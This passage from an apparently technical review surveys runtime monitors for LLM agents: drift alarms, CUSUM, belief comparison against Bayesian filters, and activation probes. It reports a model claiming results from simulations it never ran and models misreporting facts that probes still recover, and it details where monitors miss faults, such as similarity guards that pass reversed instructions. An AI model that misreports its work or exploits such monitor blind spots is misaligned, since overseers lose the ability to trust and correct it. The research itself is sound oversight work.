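In Or's account, the baseline agent adapted to the wrong evidence, so its residuals shrank while it moved away from the original question. For example, suppose the wrong passages all point in one direction, at right angles to the agent's initial state, and each update moves the state 35% of the way towards the latest passage, matching the normal gain of 0.35 in the experiment's settings. The distances to successive passages are 1, 0.53, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.02. After four updates, the state is at a distance of 0.79 from where it started but the residual has almost vanished, so a high gain hides the fault here as it did in the leaking tank.

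But adaptation doesn't fully explain the gap between 7% and 79%. In the published algorithm, the controller intervenes only after an alarm, so the two agents should behave identically until then and reach a first alarm equally often. Removing rollback or gain modulation shouldn't change the number of first alarms either, yet it raised the detection rate to 100%. The versions probably differed in some way that the algorithm doesn't show, such as the gain they used before any alarm.

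The long delay is also puzzling, because the window contains only wrong passages after the first three, and an adapting agent produces its largest distances at the start. Alarms that come much later could reflect a slower change in the state, or chance.

Language models can become more consistent while they are wrong, even without an explicit state vector. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track, for example, budgets or warehouse stock. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, the similarity between its repeated answers to the same turn rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so an alarm triggered by growing disagreement between answers would not have gone off.

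The models' accuracy over turns 21 to 100 rose from 8–11% to 65–71% when a program replaced the full conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. The summary also shortened the input, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes.

### What the distance measures

An embedding monitor can easily detect when a query comes from an unrelated question, because the retrieved passages are usually about a different subject. It is much harder to catch a passage that is on the right subject but gets a fact wrong. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared 1,000 correct answers with versions that changed only the key fact. The average cosine distance between them was only 0.09. If an agent expects a passage about the capital of France, one that names Madrid will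 score almost as well as one that names Paris.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a production system's guard for detecting when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. The guard raised an alarm when the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite exceeded 0.4. None of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning triggered the alarm, and the largest distance among them was 0.17. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" produced a distance of 0.04. Changes to a quantity usually moved the embedding less than harmless rewording did, which is a serious weakness for an agent that works with prices or stock levels.

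Some embedding models distinguish reversed instructions from paraphrases better than others. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models ranked the reversal as more distant in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But even with one of these models, the guard did no better than chance on separately written test cases, because real paraphrases often change many words and real reversals change few.

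The alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. For example, an agent trying to find out where a film's director was born first needs a passage about the film and then one about the director. The second passage may be far from the agent's state because the search is making progress.

### The cumulative-sum test

A three-step average forgets everything older than three steps, so it is poor at catching a small shift that persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its formula:

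W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(n))

Here ℓ(n) is the logarithm of the ratio between the latest reading's probability after the change and its probability before the change. While nothing is wrong, ℓ is negative on average, and the zero in the formula keeps W from falling far below zero. After the change, ℓ is positive on average and W climbs until it passes the threshold.

For bell-curve noise and a rise of one standard deviation, ℓ is simply z − 0.5, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its normal average. If the distances in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.05, the sequence continues as follows:

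| Step | Distance | z | Average of the last three z | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

With a threshold of 4, the cumulative sum raises an alarm at step 11. The three-step average never comes close to its three-sigma threshold of 1.73. The drift score detects the same shift at step 7, but only because its threshold is much more lenient.

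With independent, normally distributed noise, a CUSUM with a threshold of 4 raises a false alarm about once in 340 readings and detects this shift after about 8 readings on average. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to about one in 940 readings and increases the average delay to only about 10. The three-sigma threshold on the three-step average has a false alarm rate similar to that of the stricter CUSUM. After the shift, each new average has only a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and because the averages overlap, the typical wait is longer than ten readings.

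Xie and colleagues explain why caution is so cheap here. For a low false-alarm rate α, the average delay is approximately:

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D

D is the average of ℓ after the change, which is 0.5 in the example. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 readings to the delay. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, D is 0.005, and the same improvement adds about 460 readings. No other test has a shorter worst-case delay at the same false-alarm rate if the readings are independent and the engineer knows their distribution before and after the change.

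### The whiteness test

The order of the residuals can reveal a fault even if their size doesn't. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) describes a theorem by Thomas Kailath that the residuals of a correct Kalman filter are white, meaning they average zero and are uncorrelated over time. If the gain is wrong, one residual helps predict the next.

To test for this, an engineer subtracts the average from the residuals and calculates their correlation with the residuals i steps earlier:

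R(i) = Σ r(t) r(t−i) / Σ r(t)²

For N white residuals, R(i) scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) uses a 3% significance level, which puts the limits at ±2.17/√N. Suppose a monitor records eight residuals of +1 standard deviation followed by eight of −1. Their average is zero and none of them is unusually large, but R(1) is 13/16, or 0.81, well above the limit of 0.54.

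A failed whiteness test can also help locate an error in the model. In *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026), the residuals for vaccinations were clearly correlated, while those for hospital admissions and deaths stayed close to the limits. The correlation arose because the model used a smooth curve in place of the real vaccination numbers. This substitution hardly affected the estimates, so a failed test doesn't always call for an alarm.

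A search agent would fail this test even when it works correctly. Its state carries over from step to step, and consecutive passages often share a subject, so their distances are correlated. The limits for a 30-step episode are also wide, at about ±0.40, so only a strong correlation would exceed them.

### Calibrating on logged runs

Most of the assumptions behind these tests don't hold for text. Cosine distances don't follow a bell curve around zero, and nobody knows in advance how they will be distributed after a fault. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds that each interaction depends on earlier ones and that normal behaviour shifts when developers update the model, its tools or its sources. An alarm should therefore look for a change in how each score depends on what came before.

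Logged runs can replace some of the missing theory. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) take the highest score from each successful run and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these scores exceed it. This limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, no matter how the scores within the run depend on each other. With their settings, a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful runs and a 5% limit at least 116.

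A simple classifier, trained on successful and failed runs, can also estimate the ratio that CUSUM would otherwise get from known distributions. On HotpotQA, with a generous limit of 40% false alarms, this method caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms in 31% of successful ones. Uncorrected scores from a model that judged each step caught 84% of failing runs, but with a false alarm rate of 60%. A few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results.

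In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied cumulative sums to 2,823 agent runs. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's features, such as the embedding of its text, the tool the agent calls and whether an error occurs. The program keeps a separate cumulative sum for each group of features and raises an alarm based on the largest. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

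Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received a wrong document. Receiving a wrong document resembles Or's misrouted search, although Dubey's embedding records only short sequences of letters and so captures less of a text's meaning. Adding features, including one that compares the tool's result with the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. Wrong but plausible values remained undetectable without an outside source.

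The calibration also applies only to the system that produced the logs. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model's runs and used it on another's, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones only slightly more often than chance. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked them correctly 88.5% of the time. An update to an agent can make its alarm useless until developers recalibrate it on new healthy runs.

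Many runs are also too short for evidence to accumulate. In an outside collection that Dubey tested, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. Şenol's simulations show that even 100 turns can be too few. With a target of 5% false alarms, a monitor that knew whether each answer was correct could reliably detect a fall in accuracy only if it was at least about 50 percentage points. Combining six conversations at each turn lowered this threshold to 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to 10. Combining conversations can reveal that a new version of a tool has made many agents worse, but it doesn't identify which run needs to stop.

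### After the alarm

Only about three of the roughly 95 episodes with an alarm recovered under Or's full controller. Or counts an episode as recovered when its drift score falls back to 85% of the threshold. This measure has the same weakness as the alarm, because an agent can lower its score by accepting the wrong evidence. Removing gain modulation raised the recovery rate from 3% to 19%, which Or attributes to more aggressive adaptation. The agents that recovered may have become consistent again without returning to the question.

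No agent recovered without tool fallback. An agent can't correct its belief by reflection alone if every new search returns passages on the wrong subject, so the runtime needs another source or a rule for stopping.

Repairs work better when the alarm identifies the error. Dubey wrote fixed checks that recalculate an agent's total from the tool results and confirm that it made every required call. The checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. The checks suit tasks with a known calculation, which an open-ended search doesn't have.

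In 55 runs with wrong answers, Dubey then returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue. This alone fixed 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. A drift score can't supply that information, because it doesn't show which of the agent's beliefs is wrong.

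## Comparing an agent's beliefs with a Bayesian filter and with the true state

Researchers who build a simulator know the true state at every step, so they can learn more than they could from a drift score. In some simulators, they can also calculate what an ideal reasoner would have believed given the same evidence. They can then tell whether an agent misread its situation or read it correctly and still acted badly.

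### Restocking a warehouse for 26 weeks

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes a simulation in which a language model restocks an electronics importer's warehouse for 26 weeks. Customers want about 20 units a week, and each unit the warehouse can't supply costs $20. Sea freight costs about $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 per unit and takes one week. Every unit in storage or in transit costs another $1 a week.

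Six hidden conditions affect the business: customer demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only weekly reports, some of them misleading. The supplier's scorecard shows a grade one step better than the true one, and for one week a false alarm at the canal looks the same as a real closure. The agent must write a rationale for each week's decision, and a small language model then lists the conditions that the rationale describes as current problems.

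The agent's actions never affect the hidden conditions, so Deb and Krishnan could replay the same 26 weeks with other decision-makers. One is a simple rule that tops up the stock on hand and on order to about 93 units every week and ignores the reports on hidden conditions. The other is a program that sees the same reports as the agent and calculates the probability of each hidden condition with an exact Bayesian filter. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short menu. The agent's skill score shows where its cost falls between the two:

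skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of filter program)

In one episode the simple rule cost $9,101, the filter program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26.

### The filter applied to port congestion

The filter predicts and corrects like the observer on the leaking tank, but its estimate is a set of probabilities. In the benchmark, the port can be clear, building up or congested. Each week, a clear port has a 6% chance of starting to build up, a port that is building up has a 30% chance of becoming congested, and a congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested. Congestion lasts at most eight weeks.

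All the other probabilities in this example are invented: last week's beliefs, the chances that a port building up stays that way (40%) or clears (30%), and the chance of each reading. The example also leaves out customs holds, which the benchmark includes.

To predict this week's chance of congestion, the filter adds up the ways the port could have become or stayed congested:

0.30 × 15% + 0.85 × 5% = 8.75%

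The weekly report then shows ships waiting ten days for a berth. The filter multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of a ten-day wait under that condition, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Port | Last week's belief | Prediction | Chance of a ten-day wait | Corrected belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 80% | 1% | 15% |
| Building up | 15% | 11% | 10% | 20% |
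| Congested | 5% | 9% | 40% | 65% |

One report of a ten-day wait raises the probability of congestion from 9% to 65%, and a second the following week would raise it to 95%. Before the first report, the filter assigned such a wait a probability of only about 5%, which is the equivalent of a large residual.

The real filter also tracks how long each condition has lasted. The six conditions develop independently, so it can handle each one separately and track only 24 possibilities in total, not counting durations. A single filter for all the combinations would have to track 3,840.

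### Correct diagnoses and expensive decisions

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 sequences of events each, 200 episodes in all. Each model faced 283 hidden failures, meaning periods in which one condition was in a harmful phase, such as congestion. In the last column of the table, a diagnosed week is one in which the agent correctly named a harmful condition. A stockout means the agent couldn't meet that week's demand.

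| Model | Hidden failures named | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule | Diagnosed weeks with a stockout, persistent stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 40% |

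The models were about equally good at identifying hidden failures, usually within a week, but their scores differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the shortest delays, yet on average they scored below a rule that ignores the evidence. DeepSeek's average is low partly because of a few very low-scoring episodes; its median skill is 0.15.

The detection figures don't count false alarms. A model that called every condition a problem every week would score 100% with no delay. The two weakest models' short delays could therefore partly reflect a tendency to report problems too often, which would also help explain their high costs.

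Deb and Krishnan call the failure to act on a correct belief the knowing-doing gap. It looks widest under persistent stress, when port congestion lasts for weeks and overlaps with a rise in demand. In these episodes, 34% to 43% of diagnosed weeks ended in a stockout, compared with 7% to 24% when the failures were short and separate.

A stockout can result from an order placed weeks earlier, so it doesn't prove that the agent ignored its diagnosis. Diagnosed weeks also had more stockouts than undiagnosed ones for every model (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe problems are easier to notice. A low stockout rate doesn't prove that the agent acted well either, because it can avoid stockouts by spending far too much on protection.

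### Why an alarm on beliefs would miss these losses

A belief alarm goes off when the agent's beliefs about the hidden conditions differ from the truth or from the filter's estimate. It would not have gone off in two expensive episodes that Deb and Krishnan describe in detail, because the agent's beliefs about those conditions were correct.

In one episode, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 while demand rose. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the growing delays in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left. It correctly noted that ships were waiting 15 days, but ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though those units were stuck in the congestion. The warehouse stood empty for four weeks, which cost $660 to $823 a week and made up roughly a third of the episode's total cost. The filter program kept placing modest orders, which arrived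 once the port had cleared.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more when 117 were already in transit. Those 197 units would cover almost ten weeks of demand. In week 6 the agent correctly wrote that the canal was reopening, but it had already committed the money. It finished with a skill of −1.45.

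Other checks might have caught both errors. Claude Sonnet 5 expected its 104 units to arrive between weeks 23 and 25, and a runtime could have warned it each time a delivery slipped. The delivery date is also a belief, but it is not one of the six conditions that Deb and Krishnan graded. For DeepSeek, a limit on how many weeks of demand an agent may have on order would have been enough, and the runtime could apply it without any information about the canal.

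The same model can do too little in one episode and too much in another. Claude Sonnet 5 ordered too little in the congested-port episode. In nine other episodes it did worse than the simple rule, and each time it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it trailed the rule. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the episodes with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in its rate, although it mentioned the spike in its rationales.

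Agents can also act against their own beliefs in much simpler settings. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracked the preferred move of the open model gpt-oss-20b as it reasoned about a grid with a key and a locked door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with the model's answers about the grid becoming correct or incorrect. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

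Better information does help some agents. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), one model plans and another acts, and the acting model should hand back control when its sub-goal is blocked. Giving the acting model the relevant facts about the state raised one measure of its decisions from 0.4% to 94.5%. With random statements or irrelevant text, the measure stayed below 1%. Developers therefore need to know which kind of failure their agent has before choosing a remedy.

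### What an exact filter requires

The skill score is somewhat unfair to the agents, as Deb and Krishnan acknowledge. They gave the filter the true transition probabilities and the average reading for each condition, but gave the agents only a description in words. For example, the true probabilities imply that congestion lasts about five weeks on average. When Claude Sonnet 5 first skipped an order, it planned to reassess the following week, hoping conditions would ease by then. Its instructions didn't give the typical length of a blockage, so part of its loss may come from missing information rather than a failure to act on what it knew.

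Some models can come close to an exact filter when the prompt specifies every probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* by asking models to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments. Recent open models nearly matched the exact answer with reasoning on, but were far from it after a few experiments with reasoning off. The protein never changed, so the models needed only the filter's correction step, not its prediction step. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run, but it matched the reference once it could execute code.

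*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. The models' updates only occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, although larger models did better. Giving STOCKTAKE's agents the same probabilities as the filter would show how much of the gap between the agents and the filter remains.

Engineers can compute an exact filter when a task has a limited number of states and they know the probability of each transition and observation. Singh and colleagues note that classical methods rely on these conditions, and that particle filters can approximate the belief when the state is continuous by tracking many sampled states. Card games, simulated machines and artificial supply chains can meet the conditions. Tasks that involve editing shared files usually can't, because nobody knows the probability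 that a colleague will delete a folder in the next hour. *PABU* (2026) makes the more general point that developers of agents know neither how the environment behaves nor what the ideal belief would be.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a possible way around this. A language model writes candidate simulators as programs, and the method scores each one by how well its simulated observations match the recorded ones. Engineers could build a filter from the best candidate, but if the filter disagreed with the agent, they wouldn't know which was wrong.

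A filter can also supply the agent's beliefs directly. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o in a game where a tiger is behind one of two doors. Each time the player listens, the sound has an 85% chance of indicating the tiger's door, so two matching sounds make the player 97% sure. When GPT-4o saw the filter's probabilities instead of the game log, it listened more often and won 38 of 40 games. It won 32 when it saw only the latest sound, and 32 when it kept its own written summary. But with the same filter it won only 21 of 25 games in a separate test, and the filter did not clearly help in a simulated attack on a computer network.

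### Losing track before the first invalid action

Researchers can compare an agent's belief with the true state without a filter if the agent writes its belief down. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built three simulators in which an agent moves objects between rooms, finds its way through locked doors or runs tools that depend on each other's output. In each step, one model call chooses an action, another updates a structured description of the world, and a third checks the action but can't block it. After every step, they compared the description with the simulator's record.

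They counted the description as failed when its average accuracy over a few steps fell below half. They examined 447 failed runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini near the difficulty level where success rates dropped. Depending on the simulator and model, the description failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs, and at the same step in 22% to 26%. The median lead was two steps. In the object-moving puzzle, Haiku's description was 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51% and 39%.

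A runtime with access to the true state would therefore often have had two steps in which to intervene. But these figures cover only failed runs. They don't show how often a description became equally inaccurate in a run that later succeeded, so the false alarm rate of such a check is unknown.

Song and Cai also varied how many things the agent had to track (the state size) and how strongly they depended on each other, with 100 runs at each of 16 settings. In the object-moving puzzle, Haiku always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more, a drop that Song and Cai compare to water reaching its boiling point. A finer search put the drop at about 14 for Haiku, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B.

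The comparison needs some caution. The puzzle for the main tests was chosen partly because success in a pilot had fallen by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings, which favours sharp drops. The paper also concludes that stronger models break down later, but GPT-4o broke down earlier than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, a January 2026 preprint, compares an agent's beliefs with the facts in two text tasks, using a model with only about 2 billion parameters. At each step, simple rules turn the agent's written state into a list of facts. Drift is the share of true facts that are missing from this list or wrong in it, and cumulative drift is the sum of these shares over all steps. For example, if 2 of 10 facts are wrong for 20 steps, cumulative drift is 4.

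In both tasks, the drift appeared early and persisted, and a longer memory made almost no difference. This is unsurprising because the environment changed some facts without notifying the agent, and memory can't supply facts the agent never received. The preprint also reports that the agent's reasoning stayed coherent while the drift grew, but its numerical measure of coherence was the length of the reasoning text, which doesn't show whether the reasoning made sense.

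### Reconstructing a belief from the log

Most agents don't maintain a structured description of the world. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a conference paper they released in September 2026, therefore infer the agent's state from its log. For an agent that changes airline bookings, the inferred state includes what it takes the booking to be, how far it has got and what it plans to do next. A separate procedure builds the correct state from the benchmark's own records, such as its database. The error at each step is:

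e = √( Σ wₖ dₖ² )

Here dₖ is the distance between the inferred and the correct value of component k, and wₖ is its weight, with the weights adding up to one. Fidelity is 1 − e. If four components have equal weight and one is completely wrong, the error e is √0.25 = 0.5. An ordinary average would give 0.25, so this measure penalises one large mistake more than several small ones.

Song and Cai then compare fidelity with the validity of each action. An action scores 1 if it is valid given what has happened so far and 0 if not. The gap is this score minus fidelity. In GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, the gap was largest, 0.857, when agents drew intermediate conclusions. Since validity can't exceed 1, average fidelity at these steps was at most 0.143. In the airline tasks, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68.

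The GAIA figure may overstate how wrong the agents were. The correct state comes from the benchmark's answer, so an agent halfway through a question could score badly for work it hasn't done yet. The airline figures are more reliable because the airline benchmark specifies the correct bookings.

An agent's wrong beliefs are hard to notice when its actions are valid, because valid actions rarely produce an error message. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents usually notice a mistake only after the environment returns an error. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

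### Errors that come in clusters

State errors also tend to occur in clusters. In simulated customer service for a shop, Song and Cai found longer runs of consecutive errors than independent errors at the same average rate would produce. A model in which one error makes the next more likely fitted the data better.

Whether an agent's errors cluster affects whether an alarm comes in time. Suppose 10% of the agent's steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, a run of errors lasts 1.1 steps on average, and an alarm that waits for a second bad step usually comes too late to help. If each error has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the average run lasts five steps, so the same alarm can still prevent much of the damage. In that case, however, engineers can't set the alarm's threshold with formulas that assume independent errors.

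How long a wrong belief lasts seems to depend on the task and the measure. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, Song and Cai estimated a 97% chance of leaving an incorrect state and an 82% chance of leaving a successful one, so agents weren't strongly trapped in their errors. But *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes agents that keep acting without progress until they run out of steps. Wang, Leong and colleagues also found wrong beliefs that persisted despite contrary evidence, though they had selected cases in which the agent ignored an observation.

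### Injected stress and natural stress

Song and Cai tested whether stress on an agent predicts its later failure. In a 64-step puzzle, they added varying amounts of stress, and the amount predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). In the shop tasks, stress that arose naturally early in a run predicted later failure with an AUROC of only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted failure about equally well, and adding the stress measure improved the prediction only slightly.

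The two figures come from different tasks, but much of the difference probably comes from the experiment's design. When researchers inject stress, they know the exact amount and can include very mild and very severe cases. They have to estimate natural stress from the log, and most runs may have similar amounts of it. An alarm that performs well on injected faults may therefore do much worse in real use. Panthi and Abdelfattah's checks, for example, caught fewer faults when the faults were modelled on real incidents.

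### What a monitor in deployment cannot measure

A monitor in deployment has the agent's observations, words and actions, but not the simulator's record of the truth.

| Quantity | Source in a simulator | Closest substitute in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| True state | The simulator's own record | Fresh queries about the facts that tools can reach |
| Best possible belief | A filter with the true probabilities | A filter with estimated probabilities, if engineers can model the task |
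| Missed faults | The known start of every fault | Faults that come to light later |
| Cost of a bad decision | A replay of the same events with other decisions | An estimate, because the events happen only once |

Part of Song and Cai's method could still work in deployment, because a program can infer the agent's state from the log without access to hidden information. For a shop assistant, the runtime could compare the inferred order status with the status in the database. The database doesn't record what the customer wants, so the runtime would need to get that from the customer.

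A deployed monitor would have the most trouble detecting the knowing-doing gap. In the episode where Claude Sonnet 5 left the warehouse empty, a real importer would have seen correct diagnoses and a bill of $8,539. Without replaying the same 26 weeks, the importer couldn't have known that the same reports contained enough information to cut the bill to $6,932.

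## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

A probe can look for a belief in the model's activations even when the agent has written or done nothing that reveals it. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To build a probe, researchers collect these lists from examples with known answers, such as whether a door is open, and train a small classifier to predict the answer. The simplest kind is linear:

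score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. A positive score could mean that the door is open.

A probe may show a belief that the agent's words do not, because a model can represent a fact correctly and still write something else, for example after a misleading instruction. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that a linear probe on the activations of two early models, BART and T5, could recover the current properties and relations of things described in a text.

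### Joining a name to an attribute

Fifty names and 50 occupations make 2,500 possible statements about who does which job, too many to give each its own probe. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read names and attributes separately and then matched each name with its attributes. They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2, and passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

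The first step uses one probe each for names, countries, occupations and foods. At every token, the occupation probe compares the activation with a stored direction for each occupation. It returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes detect two names and two occupations but don't identify who has which job.

The second step relies on a pattern from earlier work. The activation for "Greg" is roughly the sum of one part that encodes the name and another that links it to its attributes. The activation for "nurse" has a corresponding linking part. To isolate these parts, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two people's links, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, would restore the correct answer. Fifty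 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the links. The similarity between two activations z and z′ is:

d(z, z′) = zᵀ U S² Uᵀ z′

U selects the 50 dimensions and S weights them. Suppose there were only two dimensions with equal weight, and the linking parts were (1, 0) for Greg, (0, 1) for Laura and (0.9, 0.2) for "nurse". The similarity to "nurse" would be 0.9 for Greg and 0.2 for Laura, so the method would output "Greg works as a nurse".

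### Accuracy when the model's answers were false

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on those templates, short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact.

Each passage contains six facts. Exact match is the share of passages for which a method returns all six and nothing else. Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of statements in both the true set and the returned set, divided by the number in either. A method that returns five correct statements and one false one has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

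| Passages | Condition | Model's answers: exact match, overlap | Probes: exact match, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Normal | 100%, 1.00 | 97%, 0.99 |
| Stories | Normal | 93%, 0.98 | 55%, 0.90 |
| Spanish | Normal | 40%, 0.78 | 26%, 0.78 |
| Stories | Told to "Always answer the opposite" | 4%, 0.48 | 55%, 0.90 |
| Spanish | Trained to answer Spanish questions wrongly | 0%, 0.00 | 9%, 0.68 |

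Under normal conditions, asking the model worked at least as well as probing it. The probes did better when something made the model answer falsely. Instructing the model to answer the opposite ruined its answers but left the probes' accuracy on the stories unchanged. Training the model to answer wrongly lowered the probes' exact match from 26% to 9%, although they still recovered most of the facts.

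In a third test, the passages stated the genders of two workers, which sometimes contradicted the stereotypes for their jobs. The stereotypes made both methods less accurate, but affected the probes less. Some of the error therefore arose while the model was linking the facts, before it answered, and a probe can't recover a fact that the model has linked wrongly.

These tests are only partly relevant to agents. In the first two, the model received plain facts and a reason to misreport them, but an agent that overlooks an empty query result may never have formed the correct belief. The method also struggled with longer passages, since the similarity measure did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third in a passage about three people.

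### Facts that change during a task

The facts in those passages never change, whereas an agent's files and records do. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes, then instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and finally an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box.

Probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word could tell whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When probes had to locate every object mentioned, accuracy stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models keep no running record of the boxes and gather the relevant facts only once the question is clear. A monitor may therefore find little to read until someone asks a question, although a linear probe can miss a record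 stored in a more complicated form. Wang and colleagues asked the model a question and read its beliefs from the answer logits.

Other evidence suggests that models track some changes. The blog post *whack a mole with a broken hammer* describes a test with about 4,000 simulated sessions of tool calls in which a user logs in, logs out or enters a wrong password. Three wrong passwords lock the account, but this doesn't appear in the log. A probe on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B identified the session's state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words of the log.

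The probe often confused two failed logins with a locked account, and in the hardest cases it did no better than chance. Yet it was 79% to 93% confident in its wrong readings. To find out whether the model had miscounted, the blog's author trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had encoded a wrong count, both probes should have detected it. Their readings matched on only 34% of the errors, so most of the errors probably came from the probe and not from a wrong count in the model. The errors were not purely random, though, because the probe read "locked" more often the longer the session continued after the second failure. A monitor that treated every confident reading as the agent's belief would raise many false alarms here.

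### A monitor for agents that settle too early

An agent may settle on one interpretation early and then ignore evidence against it. Mehta and Datta (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026) looked for signs of this without decoding any particular fact. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded its activations at the end of the fourth step. For each question, they averaged the cosine similarity of these activations across all pairs of runs. When the activations were more similar, the runs' total lengths tended to vary less (a correlation of −0.35).

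They then tested whether the activations at step 4 could predict which questions would produce inconsistent runs. They measured this with AUROC. If each consistent question is paired with each inconsistent one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the consistent question has the higher similarity. For example, if two consistent questions have similarities of 0.95 and 0.90, and two inconsistent ones have 0.92 and 0.80, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

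The highest AUROC was 0.97, but this required ten runs per question and left out the middle 60% of questions, where consistency is hardest to predict. When Mehta and Datta included every question, the same features scored 0.73, and the best alternative scored 0.85. Using three runs per question gave an AUROC of 0.81, apparently still without the middle questions, and required running the first four steps three times.

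The monitor could not distinguish an agent committed to a right answer from one committed to a wrong answer. The average similarity was 0.90 for the 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right, and 0.93 for 21 questions on which it usually repeated the same wrong answer. The two groups overlapped, and the difference could be due to chance. Probes trained to predict from a single run whether the answer was correct also failed, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56.

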